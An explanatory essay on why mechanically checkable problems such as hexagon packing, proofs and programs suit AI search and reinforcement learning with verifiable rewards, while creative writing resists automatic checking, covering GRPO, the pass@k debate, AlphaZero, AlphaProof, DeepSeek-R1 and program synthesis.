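# Checkable problems and creative writing: where AI can find answers no human has found

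## What makes an answer checkable, and why is a story different?

Some problems have a quick, mechanical way to check whether a proposed answer is right. Even someone who is bad at Sudoku can confirm that a filled grid obeys the rules, but no comparable procedure confirms that a short story is good. This difference matters in artificial intelligence because a computer that can check its own attempts can make a great many and keep the ones that work. General reasoning systems are AI systems meant to solve unfamiliar problems in any field by reasoning and search, not by recalling how people answered similar ones. Researchers have looked for them mainly in the formal sciences and program synthesis, because answers there can be checked mechanically. The formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic, derive their claims from stated rules. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program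 that meets a specification or reproduces given examples.

Most of these systems are language models, which are neural networks that first learn to predict text and that developers then adjust with further training. A language model writes a proof, a program or a poem the same way, one fragment of text at a time. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or scores an answer it did not produce. A verifier can be a person or a program. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists executable tests, parsers, rule checks and formal verification as automatic verifiers. A checkable problem (called "verifiable" in most papers) has an automatic verifier that is reliable and takes little computation to run. An open-ended task has many good answers and no agreed procedure for ranking them.

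A Sudoku checker confirms that each row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the original clues are still in place. In factorisation, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes many divisions by hand, but confirming the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. For a program that sorts lists, the verifier runs the program on some lists and compares the output with the correct order. This is a weaker check, since it covers only the lists that someone thought to try. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language, accept a proof only if it covers every case of the theorem as stated. The statement can still misstate what people meant, as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out.

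If someone asks an AI for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, a program can count the words, check the spelling and confirm that a lighthouse appears. But a hundred stories could pass all of those checks, and the program would have no way to pick out the one worth reading.

### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three conditions

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed what he called verifier's law. As Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, puts it, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks "verifiable" into five properties:

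- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** a computer can check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Continuous reward:** the check ranks solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

The reasoning behind the list comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The faster and more reliable the scores, the more the model learns in a given time. Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, and that virtually all the popular ones have the first four properties. This evidence is limited because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark without those properties would struggle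 to become popular, so there are few uncheckable tasks to compare against. The law is so far a well-motivated conjecture.

Wei's example of a task with all five properties is packing eleven regular hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible regular hexagon. An answer consists of two coordinates and an angle for each small hexagon, 33 numbers in all, plus the outer hexagon. The checker in *DeltaEvolve* (2026) tests that no two small hexagons overlap and that none sticks out of the outer one. It tests for overlaps using the separating axis theorem. Two convex shapes don't overlap exactly when a straight line can pass between them, and for polygons the checker only has to try lines parallel to their edges. Eleven hexagons make 55 pairs, and each pair has at most six edge directions, so the overlap test needs at most 330 small comparisons.

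*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) discards any arrangement that breaks a rule and scores the rest by the side length of the outer hexagon, where shorter is better. The paper reports that the best human result was 3.9434. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and a checker scores them, reached 3.9301. General-purpose optimisation software then reached 3.9249, and the paper's own system reached 3.9245. The last two results differ by only 0.0004, but that is enough to tell which is better.

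| Wei's property | Packing 11 hexagons | Writing a good short story |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes: no overlaps, and a shorter side wins | No: readers rank the same stories differently |
| Speed | Yes: a few hundred comparisons | No: someone has to read the story |
| Scale | Yes: computers can check many packings in parallel | Poor: every extra story costs a reader's time |
| Low noise | Yes: the same packing always gets the same score | No: the score depends heavily on who reads |
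| Continuous reward | Yes: side length ranks every valid packing | Partly: each reader can rank stories, but the rankings conflict |

For the hexagon column, the checker confirms that an arrangement fits and which of two arrangements is tighter, but not that no tighter one exists. *Hexagons in Hexagons*, Friedman's record table for these puzzles, lists the smallest *known* outer hexagon for each number. The entry for eleven improved in January 2026 and again, slightly, in February. An attempt to beat the record is fully checkable, but showing that an arrangement is the true minimum requires a proof, which is different and harder to supply.

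Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument from the history of computing in *Verifiability* (November 2025). In the 1980s, Karpathy argues, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For neural networks, the best predictor is whether the network can practise the task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt). Where these conditions fail, Karpathy writes, a network has to gain skill through lucky generalisation from other training or through weaker means such as imitation, so creative and strategic work lags behind mathematics and code.

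Fiction meets all of Karpathy's conditions except for an automated reward that people would accept. It is resettable because a model can start a new story at any time, and efficient because a model can write thousands of them. Karpathy's own list of verifiable tasks includes the time people spend watching videos, and a website could log reading time just as easily. A publisher could have a fast, scalable, continuous score for stories within a week, but it would measure how long people kept reading, which is quite different from what most people mean by a good story.

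### Preparing a check in advance

Checkability comes in degrees, and preparation can increase it. One of Wei's examples is adding two 900-digit numbers. Checking a proposed sum takes about as long as doing the addition, unless you have an answer key to compare it with. Test cases similarly help with programming exercises, because running code against a good set of tests is quicker than reading it line by line. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. Wei suggests checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player" against a list of famous ones, but you would still have to look up an obscure player who isn't on it.

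Preparing a check takes skill, and language models, which increasingly do this work, are uneven at it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked the same models both to judge whether a given program was correct and to write a test suite that could determine this for any program. The models judged well, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones). But the test suites they wrote in one attempt accepted only 19 to 42% of correct programs and included requirements that the task had never stated.

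Chen and colleagues also traced the fault to the tests' expected outputs. The models chose revealing inputs but miscalculated what a correct program should return for them. When the researchers replaced each wrong expected output with the output of a known-correct program, the number of usable test suites rose by a factor of 3.3 to 10.6.

That repair works because someone already had a correct program. An answer key likewise requires that someone has solved the problem, so it is useful for training a model on competition mathematics but not for finding results nobody knows. A search for new results needs a check like the hexagon checker, which contains only the rules of the puzzle and can score an arrangement no one has seen as easily as an old one.

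### Why a story resists a check

Could preparation do for stories what an answer key does for sums? Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a way to frame the question with information theory. Let X be the request, Y the output that the person wants, and H(Y) the uncertainty about Y before anyone has seen the request. The reliability ceiling is

R = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

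where I(X; Y) is the amount of that uncertainty which the request removes. If R is 1, the request settles the answer. Majumdar splits any shortfall, 1 − R, into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from facts that exist but that the request leaves out. The subjective gap comes from matters with no settled value, because the right output depends on the reader, the cultural moment or taste. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have neither gap (many different programs will do, but Majumdar counts programs that pass the same tests as one answer). Medical diagnosis has only the resolvable one, since more tests would help. Creative writing has a subjective gap, which on this account no model and no amount of extra information can close.

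The framework is good at separating missing information from questions that have no definite answer. An editor who wants a bleak 500-word story for teenagers can say so, which closes part of the gap. It is harder to know how much of the gap remains. Majumdar assumes that some of what matters in a story has no definite value, and his conclusion that the gap is permanent follows from that assumption. As evidence, he points out that top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum. A subjective gap would produce that pattern, but so would unreliable graders.

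Several studies have documented how much readers disagree. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gathers figures from earlier studies, including one in which people chose the better of two excerpts. On the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, agreement was above 0.4 among readers with a Master of Fine Arts degree and below 0.3 among lay readers. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated each of 100 pieces. Their agreement, on a similar scale called alpha, was 0.232 for craft and 0.036 for originality, which is barely better than chance. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* also reports a common finding that individual taste accounts for at least half the variance in aesthetic judgments in general. *Different routes to liking* describes how readers reach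 their verdicts on narratives in different ways, some through feelings such as sadness or amusement, some through intellectual interest, and some through both.

Literary judgment still isn't arbitrary. The seven readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) split four to three over one pair of stories, but all seven preferred the same story in another pair, where the difference in quality was plain. Averages also show differences that are hard to see in single ratings. The three raters who could hardly agree on craft gave stories written from one complete instruction a higher average score than stories whose instructions arrived piecemeal in 34 of 50 matched pairs, with six ties. A panel of readers is therefore a kind of verifier, though a noisy one that works best where the answer is already obvious.

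Even a panel in perfect agreement would face a second difficulty, because a story's worth depends partly on what others have already written. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined 20,000 stories written by four current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words (character names, places and professions), and more than half featured a lighthouse. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with human writers answering the same kind of prompt and found the models' narratives consistently more alike than the human ones. A reader who meets one such story may like it very much, and a verifier that looks at stories one at a time will keep approving them long after readers have tired of the repetition. A Sudoku solution, by contrast,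 stays correct however many times it is copied. Mathematicians also care about novelty, but they can check whether a proof is valid before asking whether it is new, while judging how good a story is partly means judging how new it is.

Finally, having people judge stories is slow and expensive. Two annotators for *POLARIS* (2026), a project on long stories by small models, each rated 60 pieces. They averaged 8 to 15 minutes a piece, the whole process took about a week, and their agreement was only moderate. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters in machine-written stories, needed annotators with training in literary theory and calls the labelling of 100 stories "very difficult, time-consuming and expensive". Training runs need far more ratings than that. At ten minutes each, reading 100,000 stories once would take about 16,700 hours, more than eight years of full-time work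 for one person. A language model can score stories much faster, but somebody then has to show that its scores match those of human readers, who often disagree with each other. All these ratings are also made on the spot, and it would take a year to find out whether a story stays with someone that long.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about checkable problems rests on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Computer science has an exact version of this intuition. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture that P and NP differ. If it is true, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

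Language models can also be better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a small model trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but could not generate any correct routes itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this pattern to people picking out a name from a list when they could not recall it unaided. Where the pattern holds, a model can draft several answers, choose the one it judges best and beat its own average. The size of that improvement is called the generation-verification gap.

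But for many tasks, checking an answer takes longer than producing one. Wei gives two examples. Checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

Computability theory has a starker case, which people have argued about at length on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether any given program halts. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* gives a version of the proof. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of whatever it predicts. The prediction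 would be wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist.

This comparison may be unfair, because the person producing a program can choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle anything that anyone might submit. The checker's job would be much easier if they could send back confusing programs and ask for clearer ones. It would help even more to demand evidence along with the answer. For example, nobody knows a fast way to confirm that the product of two large primes has exactly two prime factors, but the check is easy if the primes are supplied too. Evidence makes many answers easier to check, though it works better for some claims than for others. Someone who finds a security hole in a program can demonstrate it by breaking in, but there is no such demonstration that a program has no holes.

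The larger dispute is about how much of ordinary life resembles the easy cases. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano the view that solutions are generally easy to check, and disagrees. Wentworth argues that thorough research on a randomly chosen keyboard, chair or refrigerator will usually show that it is worse than it should be in ways the buyer never noticed. Several commenters replied that Christiano claims instead that verification is easier than generation, and that a buyer who misses a refrigerator's flaws would be unlikely to build a better one. One said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one. Wentworth answered that watertightness is easy to check but that what matters often is not. For example, a badly placed desk and screen feel fine at first but give their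 owner a sore neck much later.

Both sides can be right, because an answer can be easier to check than to produce and still be hard to check. If an answer takes a thousand hours to find and a hundred to check, checking is ten times easier but still far too slow for a search that has to score a million attempts. Such a search needs a check that is fast and reliable in absolute terms, and it hardly matters how much easier checking is than producing. Both properties are on Wei's list, and the hexagon puzzle has them.

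Who does the checking also matters, because models check answers less reliably than the example of Hamiltonian cycles suggests. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without showing them the correct answers. The graders recognised correct answers more readily on easy problems, and they missed more errors when the answers came from stronger models. A model that grades well today may therefore do worse when grading its successors' answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems did not improve its ability to check its own solutions to the same degree, though training it to check did make it better at solving.

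*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) goes further and argues that the old intuition is now reversing for programming. Models write elaborate software easily, and checking that it does what the user wanted has become harder than writing it. A test suite only approximates what the user wanted, and users often cannot state that in full until they see a program get it wrong. The hexagon puzzle avoids this problem because the only goal is a shorter side.

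## How does an automatic check let a machine go beyond human examples?

A language model first learns to imitate people, because text prediction trains it to give more probability to whatever a person wrote next. If the text were records of chess games, the model would learn to make the moves people make, including blunders, and training would make it less likely to play a brilliant move that appears in none of the games. With selection by outcome, the model instead picks its own moves, a program checks who won, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. This works even if nobody has played those moves before or understands why they work.

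The most famous example comes from board games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating the games of strong human players. In 2017 DeepMind removed that stage in AlphaGo Zero, then extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. AlphaZero started with the rules of each game and a neural network with random settings, and it played against itself. In each position, the network picked out promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search program used these estimates to explore several hundred continuations, and it usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had selected and to predict the winner more accurately, which improved the next round of search.

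For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human Go games. It became better than the self-taught network at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught network beat it at Go after less than a day of training. So predicting experts' moves and winning at Go are different skills. In a 1,000-game chess match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, and lost 6.

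This is harder to do with language. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves. A model with random settings would almost never produce a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reward. Language models therefore have to start from imitation, and how far beyond it a check can take them is an open question.

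### Searching with a checker

The simplest way to use a check involves no training at all. A program asks a model for many attempts at one problem and keeps whatever the verifier accepts. If each attempt has a chance p of being correct, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of getting at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the probability p that a model solves a problem on any one attempt is 0.001. Anyone who reads a few of its answers will conclude that it can't solve the problem, but 5,000 attempts have about a 99% chance of including a correct answer. Reaching 99% takes roughly 4.6/p attempts, so a problem with a p ten times smaller needs ten times as many, and if p is zero, no number of attempts is enough. This formula assumes that the attempts are independent. In evolutionary program search they are not, because each new attempt is built from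 the best earlier ones so that p rises as the search goes on.

The correct answer is only useful if the verifier can pick it out. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also wrongly accepts a share f of the bad ones. The share of accepted answers that are actually correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p at 0.001 and f at 0.01, the 5,000 attempts contain about 5 correct answers, and the verifier also accepts about 50 wrong ones. Only 9% of the answers it accepts are therefore correct. If f is 0.000001 instead, 99.9% are correct. The table gives this share for two levels of difficulty.

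| Share of wrong answers accepted (f) | Correct share when p = 0.001 | Correct share when p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 50% |

N does not appear in this formula, so more attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change the share that are correct. For nearly all of them to be correct, f must be well below p. If a model gets homework problems right half the time, a judge that catches 99% of wrong answers is good enough, because 99% of the answers it accepts will be correct. But if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, most of the answers the same judge accepts will be wrong. Harder problems therefore need a more reliable judge, and unsolved problems are presumably among the hardest.

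A proof assistant comes close to meeting this demand. It can accept a false proof only if there is a bug in the small core of code that checks each step, so people can run it on millions of attempts and keep what passes. A judge such as a language model reading proofs in ordinary English is much less reliable. Two judges with f at 0.01 would have a combined rate of 0.0001 if their mistakes were independent, but models trained on similar text tend to accept similar bad arguments. The false-acceptance rate can also rise as the model being judged improves, since graders miss more errors in the work of stronger models.

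### One step of training

Search has to start from scratch on every new problem. Training is meant to raise p, the chance that an attempt gives a good answer, so that the model finds good answers sooner, including on other problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems and a program scores each attempt. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

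Yue and colleagues discuss a problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition in which the solver must find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The answer is 73. In one step of GRPO, the model might write eight solutions, and the verifier compares each final number with 73. If two match, those two receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus that mean, or +0.75 for the correct solutions and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training then makes every fragment of text in the correct solutions somewhat more likely and every fragment in the wrong ones somewhat less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The usual version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, giving about +1.73 and −0.58.

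The mean roughly measures how hard the problem currently is for the model. If seven of the eight solutions were correct, each correct one would receive only +0.125 before the division, while a single success among eight would receive +0.875. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to make this estimate. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

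When all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show that the problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same happens when all eight succeed, but then there is less left to learn. At p = 0.001, all eight attempts fail 99.2% of the time, so training would have to visit the problem about 125 times, on average, to see one success. A search can make 5,000 attempts at a single chosen problem, but a training run that makes only eight attempts at each problem will mostly learn from what the model can already do. AlphaZero did not have this difficulty because its opponent was always as good as it was, so every game that didn't end in a draw had a winner to learn from.

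### AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It chose proof steps where AlphaZero chose moves, and Lean checked whether the proof was complete. A language model created its practice material by translating about a million problems from ordinary mathematical English into tens of millions of formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and the system could learn from proving or disproving it.

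At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the students had. AlphaProof spent part of that time training on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. This gets around the difficulty with failed groups, because some variations are easy enough to prove, and what the system learns from them can help it prove the original.

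In January 2025, DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that a simpler recipe worked on an ordinary language model. OpenAI had released a reasoning model called o1 some months earlier but kept the details of its training secret. Yue and colleagues note that R1 was the first model with downloadable weights to match or surpass o1. DeepSeek also described how it made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, without any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, plus a little for laying out the response properly. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest, rose from about 16% to over 70%. The solutions also grew longer, and the model began to check its own work and start again when something looked wrong.

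According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), DeepSeek found that training by reinforcement alone was slow and produced badly structured output that mixed languages. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not penalize reasoning that switches between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek trained the model to imitate a modest number of readable solutions before starting reinforcement.

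### Does the training add ability?

Yue and colleagues asked whether R1-Zero's self-checking, which seemed like something the model had discovered, was already present in the base model. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for search. At k = 1, this measures how well a model usually does, and at k = 256 it comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all. If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model when both get hundreds of attempts.

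In these experiments it did not. The trained models won at small k, and the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. The same pattern held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one run, on a base model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the two measures moved in opposite directions on the training problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
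|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On problems outside the training set, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model quicker to find answers it could already reach and slightly narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, they found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written-out reasoning stayed well above its base model at every k.

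Even if this conclusion is right, a model is not limited to human examples. A base model can recombine what it has read into text that nobody has written, and a small fraction of that text may contain correct new answers. If a model produces a valid proof of an open conjecture once in a million attempts, it can already prove the conjecture in the sense that pass@k measures. Someone still has to generate and check the attempts, so RLVR helps if it raises the success rate from one in a million to one in a thousand.

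#### Lucky answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), an early reply, disputes pass@k as a measure because it gives credit for a right answer after wrong reasoning, and because a model can easily get a right answer by luck in hundreds of attempts. The paper instead uses CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. On that measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models for every number of attempts.

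Yue and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. In a set of school-level problems, the base model had answered 25 of the hardest correctly, and for 24 of those at least one attempt used sound reasoning. On the AIME the count was 5 of 6. The base models also caught up in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible. So luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. But reading by hand is fallible too. Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution to the problem about the 900 residents as a correct response. Its final calculation gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and uses 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73.

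#### Why the range narrows

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the fall in pass@256 that leaves room for new ability. If a model solves a problem just once in eight attempts, its chance of success on each attempt is probably somewhere near 1/8. The chance that 256 attempts would all fail is then (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion, so more practice on that problem cannot improve pass@256. But it can make other problems harder to solve, because it keeps concentrating the model on a few approaches and makes the rarer ones that those problems need even less likely. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

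A falling total can therefore hide gains. On three benchmarks outside the training set, the base model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. Early in training the model solved 70 of these, and by the end it still solved 38. Over the same run it stopped solving 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. The evidence for the gains is weak, since only 3 of the final 38 had five or more correct attempts, and a single success in 256 may be luck. The losses are somewhat better supported, because the base model had solved 32 of the 152 at least five times.

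If overtraining is the cause, the remedy is to stop training the model on problems it can already solve. Chen and colleagues concentrated training on problems where few or none of the model's eight attempts succeeded. They used a reward that pushes down wrong attempts even when all eight are wrong, so the model still learned from those problems. This kept pass@256 level with the base model or slightly above it on three benchmarks, and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems out of 30. The losses therefore seem avoidable, but showing that training lets a model solve many new problems requires other evidence.

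#### Is the check doing any work?

If RLVR only makes likely answers likelier, the verifier might be unnecessary. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* by training the same models with the same algorithm on two different rewards. One reward was for correct answers, and the other was for answers to which the base model already gave a high probability, whether or not they were right. Training with the second reward is known as distribution sharpening.

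A model with 4 billion parameters started at 29.5% on the 2024 AIME. Training on correct answers raised its score to 40.9%. Sharpening instead raised it to 35.4% at best, and by the end of training the score had fallen to 12.0%. It fell because sharpening favors probable texts, and short texts tend to be more probable than long ones, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. The model therefore learned to stop reasoning early.

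Sharpening thus produced about half of the improvement, which supports the view that much of RLVR's effect is to bring out answers the model could already produce. The other half needed the verifier. Even the 35.4% depended indirectly on a check, because someone has to score the model against known answers to know when to stop. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained on correct answers also solved 66.7% of problems, against 45.6% for its starting version. This does not contradict Yue and colleagues' result, because their base models often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up.

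#### Longer training and more attempts

Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table took 450 steps, which may have been too short. ProRL trained a small model for thousands of steps. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this extended what the model could solve on puzzles where it had started out doing badly. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that progress stalled after about 3,000 steps, and that raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 restarted it. A problem with a chance of success per attempt of p = 0.001 produces at least one success in 1.6% of groups of 16 but in 40% of groups of 512, so the model starts to learn from many more hard problems.

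The improvement was small. After about 134 more hours with 16 attempts, the mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 attempts, it reached 62.9 after about 123 hours and was still rising at 174 hours. These scores are for single attempts, so they show that training was still helping but cannot show whether the model solved anything its base model never could. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 attempts to 32. It raised pass@k a little, but the base model still eventually overtook the trained one.

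#### Getting off zero

Sun and colleagues report the clearest case of a model gaining a new ability. They based programming puzzles on a 2010 browser game about sorting robots and wrote them in a new language, so that no model could have seen solutions while learning to predict text. On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Training with ordinary GRPO didn't help, as expected, because GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of attempts, and attempts that all fail get the same score.

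Programs come with test cases, however, and a program that passes three tests out of ten is better than one that passes none. The researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions, but the model had begun to produce one occasionally. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly until the model solved every puzzle in the test set. Without partial credit, which is the continuous reward on Wei's list, the model had learned nothing. To test how far such skills carry over, the researchers used a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar elements, but did much worse on problems that needed a different kind of idea.

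Cai and colleagues used a different method to get models past a zero success rate. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could do, then showed it a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit before returning to GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed 256 times, 226 became solvable. The method combines the two ways of learning, since a little imitation produces the successes and selection by outcome then makes them reliable.

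*AuXSpec* (2026) found a large gain without such help. It trained a model to write formal specifications for programs and compared it with the same model before reinforcement learning. After 256 attempts, the trained model had solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model 85.7%. The trained model had passed 85.7% within eight attempts. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so thousands of attempts might close more of it. Even so, the trained model was still ahead at 256 attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues saw the starting model overtake the trained one.

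Task difficulty probably explains some of the disagreement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right after it. The untrained model solved each of them within 64 attempts, and much of the benefit of short training came from changes in how the model laid out its answers. Problems this easy leave little new to learn. The experiments in this dispute also used models that are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters and usually far fewer.

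A likelier answer and a new ability are also harder to tell apart than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers a problem that takes five consecutive steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, that rises to 17%. The effect is larger for longer problems. With ten steps, the same improvement raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from about 0.15% to 99.9%. On pass@256 that would look like a new ability, although training had only made the model more reliable at steps it already knew.

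This works only if the model already knows every step. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or both, and then applied reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. The models taught only one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The model taught both learned which to use for each kind of puzzle and did better, but training did not produce a method missing from the examples in any of the three cases.

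## What is program synthesis, and why does it suit this kind of search?

In program synthesis, a computer searches for a method of solving a problem by combining smaller operations. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked whether a machine could derive a circuit from a logical description of its behaviour, and researchers have worked on versions of the question ever since. The most widely used result is probably Flash Fill, a feature that Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. It infers a rule from one or two examples that the user types, then fills in the rest of the column.

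Suppose someone has a column of names and types "A.L." beside "Ada Lovelace". A synthesiser has a stock of simple operations, such as splitting a text at its spaces, taking the first letter of a word, adding a full stop and joining pieces together. It combines these into candidate programs, runs each one on "Ada Lovelace" and keeps those that return "A.L.". Several quite different rules pass:

| Rule | Ada Lovelace | Alan Turing | Ludwig van Beethoven |
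|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "A.L." | A.L. | A.L. | A.L. |
| Take characters 1 and 5, with a full stop after each | A.L. | A. . | L.i. |
| Take every capital letter, with a full stop after each | A.L. | A.T. | L.B. |
| Take the first letter of every word, with a full stop after each | A.L. | A.T. | L.v.B. |

A second example, "A.T." for Alan Turing, eliminates the first two rules. The other two differ only on names like Beethoven's, and more computing can't determine which one the user wants without an example of that kind from the user.

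### The size of the search

If a program has 12 steps and the synthesiser can choose among 10 operations at each, there are 10^12 possible programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need about 12 days to try them all. With 20 steps it would need about three million years.

Now suppose a guide, such as a neural network, uses the examples to narrow each step to the two most promising operations. That leaves 2^12, or 4,096, programs, which the same computer tests in a few thousandths of a second. Even the 20-step search takes only about a second.

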